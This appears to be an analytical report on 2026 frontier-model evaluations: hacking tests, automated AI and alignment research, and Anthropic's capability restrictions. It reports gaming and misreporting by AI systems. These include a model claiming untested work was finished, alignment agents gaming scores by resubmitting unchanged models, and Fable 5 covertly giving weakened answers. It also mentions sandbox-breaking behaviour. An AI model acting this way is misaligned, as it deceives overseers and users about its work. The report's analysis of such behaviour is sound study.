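GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, in which a model starts without login details and has to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the network, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

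Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Sol never solved it. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A router setting unintentionally made AISI's test easier by letting the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows protection that did not work in the simulation, and no security staff were watching for intruders. However, AISI expects that larger budgets or better tools would improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity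 test*, 2026).

The way the models won bears most directly on AI research, because a good machine-learning researcher works in much the same way when a training run goes wrong. The models had a goal but no instructions for reaching it. According to the technical report quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

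## Machine-learning research skill and the speed of AI development

Alignment research and automated AI development involve largely the same hands-on work, so they are much harder for a developer to tell apart than software repair and network intrusion. Anthropic describes the danger as AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

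### What alignment work shares with ordinary machine learning

Safety research and commercial AI development overlap most in how they train models. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built proposed 1,601 methods for correcting bad behaviour in models, most of them standard. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had produced itself. Of those for reducing power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Companies use the same techniques to make chatbots more helpful.

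Evaluations also need the same engineering whatever they measure. Someone has to load a model, run it on thousands of questions, score the answers and check that the difference from the previous version isn't noise. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a more specialised aim, but its code records a model's internal activity and often trains a second, smaller network on the recordings, which is routine work for a machine-learning engineer.

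The most likely exception is conceptual work, such as deciding whether a result means the model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls such tasks "fuzzy" and argues that neither people nor AI agents can reliably check many of them. An automated programme could then produce a convincing safety case that contains a serious mistake and gives its developers unjustified confidence. Capabilities research also needs judgement, but a bad idea there usually leads to a poor score, whereas a mistaken belief that a model is safe may not be discovered until much later, if at all.

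### Speeding up a training run

Anthropic once used its suite of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly speed up AI research much. In the best-known task, the model has to speed up code that trains a small language model, and the code must still pass correctness tests. On average, Claude Opus 5 made training 68.54 times as fast on the easy version and 14.19 times as fast on the hard version, which starts from code that is already optimised.

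| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Equivalent human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up language-model training, easy | 69.61× | 68.54× | above 4×: 4 to 8 hours |
| Speed up language-model training, hard | 8.36× | 14.19× | above 4×: 4 to 8 hours |
| Speed up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) | 430.93× | 449.46× | 300×: 40 hours |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 29.55 | 31.3 | above 12: 4 hours |
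| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 4.51 | 5.68 | below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Write a new compiler | 85.3% | 80.91% | 90%: 40 hours |

The last column can't be used to convert a speed-up of 68× into weeks of human work. On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a speed-up of 4× with one hour of human effort, 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty, so the first hour multiplies the speed by far more than the last. The training task has no published human-time equivalent for speed-ups above 4×.

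Opus 5 passed the human threshold on every task in the suite except forecasting and the compiler, and several of the others are saturated. Anthropic therefore no longer relies on the suite when it decides whether a model is dangerous. Failing the tasks would have been reassuring, but passing them doesn't show that a model can do a research engineer's job, because each task has a clear goal and an automatic score.

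Scores on these tasks also depend on how persistently a model works. When Anthropic re-ran the easy training task in June 2026, after finding that earlier results had varied with the type of processor, Opus 4.7 averaged 50.67× and its successor, Opus 4.8, averaged 32.64×. The newer model typically stopped after one round of improvements because it judged the result good enough, but its best attempts came close to the older model's best. Its lower average therefore mostly reflects less consistent effort rather than less engineering skill.

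### Whether AI research is getting faster

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. For the second test, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI. It found no such doubling with Mythos 5 in June or with Opus 5 in July, describing the acceleration as "well short" of a doubling in June and "short" of one in July. In both months it reported that the gains were concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement.

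Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic withholds most of its internal measures for competitive reasons. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6, and concluded that it didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. METR objected in particular to the staff survey, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated everything.

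METR tested Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its ability, so METR based this judgement partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

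Anthropic's examples of failure come from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. When an engineer asked it to monitor a new software release, it checked for only one type of error and reported no sign of errors while tens of thousands of another type accumulated. Mistakes like these slow a research team down because a person has to recheck the model's work.

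This may explain how staff can feel far more productive while the company as a whole speeds up much less. According to gentic.news, a news aggregator, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated in March 2026 that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code had by then become the bottleneck, an instance of Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

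overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding four times as fast, the whole project runs 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but it measures who directs the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% corresponded to 26% of the time and Claude finished its share instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.35 from that share alone. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be higher. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work without the pace having doubled.

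Research judgement may be improving too. The aggregator reports that Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one the human had chosen. The best model's step was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project someone else has framed is easier than choosing the project, but the trend is a reason to doubt that these models' weak judgement is permanent.

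### Research without a score to climb

Tests of research skill have mostly used tasks that a program can grade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can produce a result worth publishing.

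Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public, so the agent they tested could not look up the answers. They gave the agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, the central research question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

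The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors'. They then dismissed their own hypotheses after testing them on small data sets they had picked by hand or generated, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and less than half of the model budget spent, although their papers fell short of the standard they had set.

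The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the researchers later noticed. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software reproduced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the first set-up a less likely explanation.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same question in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They preferred this design to anonymous peer review partly because reviewing at large conferences is noisy. When NeurIPS ran two committees on the same submissions, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5.

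A larger comparison, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), also found that research was harder for models than engineering. It tested twelve models on 64 software engineering and research tasks. When every requirement was written down, average success on the first submission was 89.1% in software and 49.0% in research. When the models had to infer some of the requirements, the frontier models kept 56% to 81% of their full score on software tasks and 30% to 66% on research tasks.

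### Automated alignment researchers

Opus 4.8, whose papers the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected, did very well at alignment research when the problem came with a score. Chen and colleagues had it work on ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks, made-up claims and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

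The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (best possible score − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each one. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%, so an agent could not score well by doing well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

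For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improved models also did better in almost every case in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another.

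Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents were also much cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour in model fees compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, which is less than the $1,200 for a researcher's eight-hour day.

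Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. This finding and the sensible directions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents proposed suggest that current models can find a reasonable approach in the existing literature. They struggle later, when they have only their own judgement to rely on to recognise that the approach has failed.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score through random variation. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that a model that pursued high scores more aggressively might manipulate its tests more skilfully.

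In a setup closer to real AI development, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a test of aligned behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. The test covers only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning.

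Little in this system is specific to safety. The agents propose a method, train a model, read the score and try again, and the same loop would run if the score measured mathematics or coding. Kirgis and colleagues list a benchmark, PostTrainBench, in which agents do roughly this, training small models to answer questions better. Chen and colleagues expect the loop to work more slowly for alignment, because serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If they are right, better automated researchers could speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, even though both use the same skill.

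In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents built on ten different models each post-trained the same base model, with instructions that didn't mention safety. On a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the base model scored 16.9, and the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse agents scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. These three refused between 54% and 64% of the harmful requests, compared with 99% for the version that Nvidia had trained for users. Part of the increase in scores came from making the model competent, because the base model's answers were seldom useful. The agents were skilled enough to improve the model, but the safety of the models they produced depended on their instructions and on each agent's habits.

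### Do the same models lead in both kinds of research?

If skill at alignment research were distinct from skill at machine learning, some models should rank much higher on one than the other. No published study seems to have tested the same large group of models on both. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 for most of their work and did not rank models.

The closest comparison is *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best matches it among 131,072 features of a Google model. It writes sample texts, looks at which features respond and submits one. Tan and colleagues then check how strongly the feature responds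 to the concept, whether it stays inactive on similar texts without the concept, and whether boosting it pushes the model's writing towards the concept.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked first among ten agents with an overall score of 65.82, but its lead over Opus 5 (65.41) was smaller than the variation between runs. Features chosen by human experts scored 85.56. The agents nearly matched the experts at telling the concept apart from similar texts (92.91 for the best agent, 98.92 for the experts) but were far behind at changing what the model wrote (31.47 and 57.75). They often misread their own measurements, a problem similar to one Kirgis and colleagues saw in a different kind of research.

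Tan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between these interpretability scores and a general capability index, but across only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how such small samples can mislead. It found an apparent trade-off in safety scores, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. The general index is also only a stand-in for machine-learning engineering scores, which nobody compared with the interpretability scores.

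Rankings within machine learning are not stable either. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the hard training task but lost to it on the compiler, and Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor on the easy training task. Settling the question would take a study with many models, several tasks of each kind and repeated runs. Until then, the results of Opus 4.8 are the best guide. It succeeded at alignment problems with an automatic score and failed at research questions without one, so the sharper divide seems to be whether a program can check the research.

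### Restricting machine-learning help in Claude Fable 5

A developer that cannot train a model for safety research alone can still try to control what users do with it. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. The two have the same parameters, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate programs that look for requests on restricted topics. These topics include hacking, biology, chemistry and speeding up frontier AI development.

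Anthropic aimed this restriction narrowly at work such as building pretraining pipelines, writing the software that runs training across many machines, and designing AI chips. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company says it is concerned that its model might help competitors build systems as risky as its own with weaker safeguards, but that it is unsure how serious this risk is.

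In the first version, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. Critics objected that a tool should either do the job or openly refuse. Researchers could not tell a secretly weakened answer from an honest failure, so an experiment that relied on Fable 5 could go wrong without anyone knowing why. Within days Anthropic told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to the model receive a refusal with a reason.

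Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to Anthropic's policy in a post quoted by Fortune. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that the frontier doesn't advance. Anthropic does the reverse, because its own researchers keep the full model. Which approach slows development more depends on whether the greater risk comes from the leading company or from less careful ones catching up.

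The restriction depends on who is using the model and for what purpose, and it leaves the skill in the model. It also targets the engineering of very large training runs, which most alignment research doesn't need, so a safety researcher who fine-tunes small models should rarely run into it. Those who do lose some help but still have a strong assistant. Opus 4.8 ran Chen and colleagues' automated researchers and averaged a 32.64× speed-up on Anthropic's easy training task, a little under half of Mythos 5's 69.61×.

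## Models trained without cybersecurity tasks

Claude Fable 5's filters control who can use a dangerous skill. For several other models in 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the hacking skill itself by leaving cybersecurity exercises out of training. It released models that were better at hacking in the same months, so outsiders can compare the two groups in something close to a natural experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in more than their cybersecurity training.

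### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic described the restriction differently for each model. For Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, it reported efforts to reduce cyber skill without reducing the model's other abilities. It intentionally avoided cyber training for Opus 4.8, released in May. In June, it described Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, only as not optimized for cyber. In July, it wrote that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) described this as the same approach Anthropic had taken with Opus 4.8 and noted that the hacking scores rose anyway.

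Efforts to reduce a skill act on what the model already knows, including whatever pretraining taught it about security flaws. Leaving hacking exercises out of later training only means that this training doesn't build on that knowledge. "Not optimized" is the weakest claim, since a developer could include some hacking exercises without making them a priority.

A model can also learn hacking skills that its developers didn't intend to teach. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text that other models had generated. If a model with strong hacking skills, such as Mythos Preview, generated some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned useful habits from it.

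Opus 4.7 provides little evidence on its own. It did nearly as well as GPT-5.4 on AISI's expert hacking tasks, but outsiders can't tell how much the effort to reduce its hacking skill achieved without a score for a version trained without that effort. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the next model was better at hacking than Opus 4.7, so any effect did not keep hacking skill at that level for long.

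Anthropic has disclosed less about the Mythos models, with which Opus 5 is compared. It said that it did not explicitly train the first of them, Mythos Preview, for hacking, though some outsiders doubt this. Its chapter on Opus 5's hacking ability compares the model with Mythos 5 on many tests without explaining how much hacking practice Mythos 5 had. The cyber chapter for Mythos 5.1, an updated version from September, doesn't open with such an explanation either. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in almost the same words.

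The clearest hint, though indirect, comes from SecurityWeek, which reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive training. This suggests that Mythos 5 had such training, but Anthropic may mean only that Opus 5 would have been better at writing exploits with it. Outsiders therefore know the stated policy for Opus 5 but have to guess how Mythos 5 was trained.

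### The tests

Anthropic ran all the models with safeguards off. Four of its tests have published numbers for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

The OSS-Fuzz evaluation is named after Google's automated bug-hunting service for open-source software. The model receives an entry point into a fully patched program and must find and exploit a flaw without any hint about where one might be. The evaluation has about 830 entry points across 228 projects. Causing a memory crash scores 0.2, and the score rises with the degree of control, up to 1.0 for taking over the program's execution.

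The Firefox test starts one step later, with Anthropic giving the model 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets five attempts starting from each kind of crash, 250 in all. Gaining control of a register, one of the small storage slots in a processor, earns half marks. The test leaves out the outer protections of a real browser.

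ExploitBench also starts from known flaws, using 41 that have been repaired in Chrome's V8 engine. Anthropic ran each model 410 times, with ten attempts per flaw. The first five attempts were uninterrupted, and in the other five an automatic message urged the model to continue if it stopped early.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack in stages that depend on one another, against defensive monitoring and simulated employees, and recover when a step fails. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

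| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of distance covered by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox: at least half marks | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: completed operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
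| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The last column shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8 towards Mythos 5:

share covered = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For full Firefox exploits, the share covered is (52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8), or 55%. If hacking practice were the only difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the share covered would be the gain from general improvement, and the rest would be the gain from practice. General improvement would then account for nearly all of the gain in finding flaws and about half of the gain in exploiting them.

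Sonnet 5 was far behind. It produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the operations on CyScenarioBench.

### Hacking skill that grew without practice

The strongest evidence in the table is the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because Anthropic says it did not deliberately train either model on hacking. Full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. These gains are too large to be due to chance, and if Anthropic's statements are accurate, they are not due to deliberate hacking training either.

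Opus 5's gains in coding and long computer tasks would plausibly raise its exploit scores too, since exploits take many steps in a row. The Firefox results fit this, as Opus 4.8 could often get a foothold but usually couldn't finish the exploit. Among attempts that earned at least half marks, Opus 4.8 finished 22 of 172 (13%), Opus 5 finished 131 of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225 (98%).

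This is some kind of transfer, but the comparison can't show whether Opus 5 learned new skills or got better at using what it had learned about exploits in pretraining. It also doesn't show that coding practice caused the whole gain, since Anthropic probably changed much else between the two releases.

By July, leaving hacking out of training was not enough to limit a model's hacking ability. Opus 5 came close enough to Mythos 5 in hacking ability that Anthropic gave it cyber filters resembling Fable 5's. The main difference is that Opus 5 may search source code for flaws for any user, because defenders do this more than attackers. Its filters still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source.

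### A partial separation

Opus 5's results show that research skill and exploit skill can diverge to some degree. Anthropic rates its AI research ability as comparable to that of Mythos 5. On the easy version of the task to speed up language-model training, Opus 5 closed 97% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, although part of that gap arose because Opus 4.8 stopped early. On the harder version, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5. Yet it produced 41% fewer full exploits than Mythos 5 on Firefox and 25% fewer on ExploitBench.

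A developer would value that gap, but it is modest, and a model that writes a working browser exploit in more than half of its attempts is still dangerous. The gap is also in the part of hacking least like ordinary programming.

The shares depend on the scale. In raw percentages, a rise from 5% to 10% counts the same as one from 50% to 55%, although the first may take much more skill. A common alternative is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, Opus 5 covered 98% of the distance on finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, 56% on full Firefox exploits and 45% on CyScenarioBench, all close to the raw figures. On ExploitBench, the share rises from 75% to 91% because Opus 4.8 scored so close to zero.

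Chance affects some rows more than others. CyScenarioBench has only nine scenarios, so each is worth 11 points, and Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is smaller than that. The 41% could easily have been 20% or 70%. The OSS-Fuzz exploits are rare, and if Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 against 13 would still occur about one time in twenty. The Firefox gap of 36 points over 250 attempts is much harder to attribute to chance, even though attempts from the same crash are related.

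The 99% figure for finding flaws may be the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 on every exploit measure that Anthropic reported, with 222 full exploits on ExploitBench, 17 on OSS-Fuzz and a 98.0% success rate on Firefox. But it found flaws in 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ in strength but scored within 1.3 points of each other on this measure, so they probably hit a ceiling, perhaps because the remaining programs have no flaws that any of them can find. Opus 5 may therefore have been further behind at finding flaws than its OSS-Fuzz score suggests.

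The model receives the crashes at the start of the Firefox test, so half marks are better described as the first stage of exploitation. Anthropic instead treats half marks as a measure of finding flaws, and concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding them.

### Other explanations for the gap with Mythos 5

Either missing practice or a smaller size could explain why Opus 5 trails at exploits. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, but it sold Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5, and price is a rough hint of size. A larger model can store more rare details about how particular programs lay out their memory, which exploit work depends on.

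Anthropic trained neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 4.8 for hacking, and their virology scores are almost equal, but Opus 4.8 completed about seven times as many CyScenarioBench operations. If two models without cyber training can differ that much, a gap in hacking ability between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 need not come from cyber training.

The two models are also only loosely matched on general ability. On Anthropic's capability index, Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), which implies standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.1 points. Opus 5's 0.8-point lead then has a standard error of about 3, so Mythos 5 could really be five points ahead. If five points mean about as much on this index as on Epoch AI's, a lead of that size would be enough to explain a good part of the exploit gap.

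The two scores are also based on different sets of benchmarks, 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5, so at least 27 of the benchmarks behind Mythos 5's score were not used for Opus 5's. If Mythos 5 was weak on some of those, its index would be lower than on the benchmarks the two models share, and the apparent tie would be partly due to the choice of benchmarks.

A third possibility is that Opus 5 is worse at long, messy work in general. It got stuck checking its own results in Anthropic's protein-design project, which Mythos 5 finished. Something similar may happen in hacking. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, a larger set of known flaws, the model stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. This would be expected if Opus 5 gained less from extra time.

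Lack of persistence alone does not explain why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5, though. On ExploitBench, a message urging the model to continue raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 abilities, but Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 with the same prompting. If long work is Opus 5's weakness, the problem is how it uses its time.

Training two copies of Opus 5, one with hacking exercises and one without, would separate these explanations, but only Anthropic could do it.

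### What AISI found on its simulated networks

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own models, and a company can overestimate or underestimate its own products. On ExploitGym, the model under test grades whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. AISI chose its own tests, so its results are a useful check. Anthropic published AISI's findings word for word, and they show a smaller gap than Anthropic's tests do.

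AISI ran early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and judged that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On "The Last Ones", Opus 5 finished 8 of 10 attempts.

The second network, "Doing Life", resembles the first but adds basic defences: antivirus software on every machine, old communication protocols switched off, and signed traffic that an intruder can't alter. No model had completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 reached step 22 in its best attempt, one further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average and was less consistent in the later stages.

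Opus 5 did not complete "Cooling Tower", the industrial control system. It averaged more steps there than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished it. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, which shows how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to how a developer planned the training. The margins of error are also wide because there were only ten attempts per network. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

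Anthropic and AISI may both be right, because their tests require different skills. AISI builds its networks around weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who explores patiently and keeps track of what it learns can get far into these networks without writing a new exploit for a memory fault. Most of Anthropic's tests require such an exploit. If so, Opus 5's shortfall is specific to low-level exploit development, and a model without that skill could still take over a small, weakly defended company network.

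CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, because it also tests multi-stage attacks and Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 on it by 13 points. Irregular's scenarios include defenders who respond, while AISI's networks only record that an intruder has triggered an alarm. Irregular's evasion results for OpenAI's models suggest that staying unnoticed may need separate practice. But CyScenarioBench has nine scenarios, so chance explains the gap equally well.

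### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Whatever separation there was had closed by September. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its safety report. Mythos 5.1 was already strong, with a near-perfect score on Firefox. In AI research, Opus 5.5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5.1.

It is unclear whether Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5's hacking results began by saying that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. The corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such statement, but the omission doesn't show that Anthropic had resumed cyber training.

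If Anthropic kept leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training, general improvement took an Opus model past Mythos 5's level within about three and a half months of Mythos 5's release, and leaving the tasks out delayed the skill but didn't prevent it. If Anthropic had started training on hacking tasks, the quick catch-up would suggest that practice matters a good deal and that the restriction was too burdensome or inconvenient to keep.

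Opus 5.5 makes it less likely that model size explains the July gap in exploit writing between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Cost also depends on how many tokens a model writes, but that figure would be hard to explain if Opus 5.5 were much larger than Opus 5. If it is about the same size or smaller, Opus 5 probably wrote worse exploits than Mythos 5 because of differences in training, either in hacking practice or in more general improvements.

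Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, complicates the split between finding and exploiting flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, the model rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. The difference is about 150 flaws, far more than chance would produce. Some of the flaws may have appeared in training text, so part of either model's score could come from memory.

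Mythos 5.2 was only roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber tests, according to a footnote quoted in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). In July, the Opus model had matched its Mythos counterpart at finding flaws but trailed at exploiting them. By November, the Opus model trailed at finding flaws but had caught up on the other tests. The July pattern may have been due as much to which tests were saturated at the time as to withholding hacking practice from the Opus model.

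Mythos 5.2 also outperformed Opus 5.5 on nearly every other test Anthropic ran, from coding to science. A model can therefore be better in general but no better at exploits, at least on current tests, which is more evidence that the two abilities can change separately over short stretches.

### Opus 4.8 as a substitute hacker

Anthropic uses Opus 4.8, which codes well but hacks poorly, to answer cybersecurity requests that the filters on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 block. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the filters on Fable 5.1 triggered so consistently that the model performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than the older model does.

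Opus 4.8 is probably the best existing example of what safety researchers want for automating their work, a model that is skilled at research but weak at hacking. It powered Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers and did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' study, yet it almost never completed an exploit on any of Anthropic's tests. Leaving out cyber training can't fully explain this weakness, because Opus 4.6 was about as weak at exploits three months earlier. The combination held only for a limited level of research skill and for a short time. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8. In November, Anthropic was using Opus 5 as the substitute for blocked biology requests, while blocked hacking requests still went to Opus 4.8.

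## Specialised models compared with general ones

The coding, security and finance models with published comparisons are mostly general models with an emphasis on one subject, although training a model for a single domain looks like a more direct way to get uneven skills than training a general-purpose model such as Opus 4.8. They improve in their own subject and lose little elsewhere, so a coding model usually keeps the biology knowledge of the general model it was built from.

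### Three ways to build one

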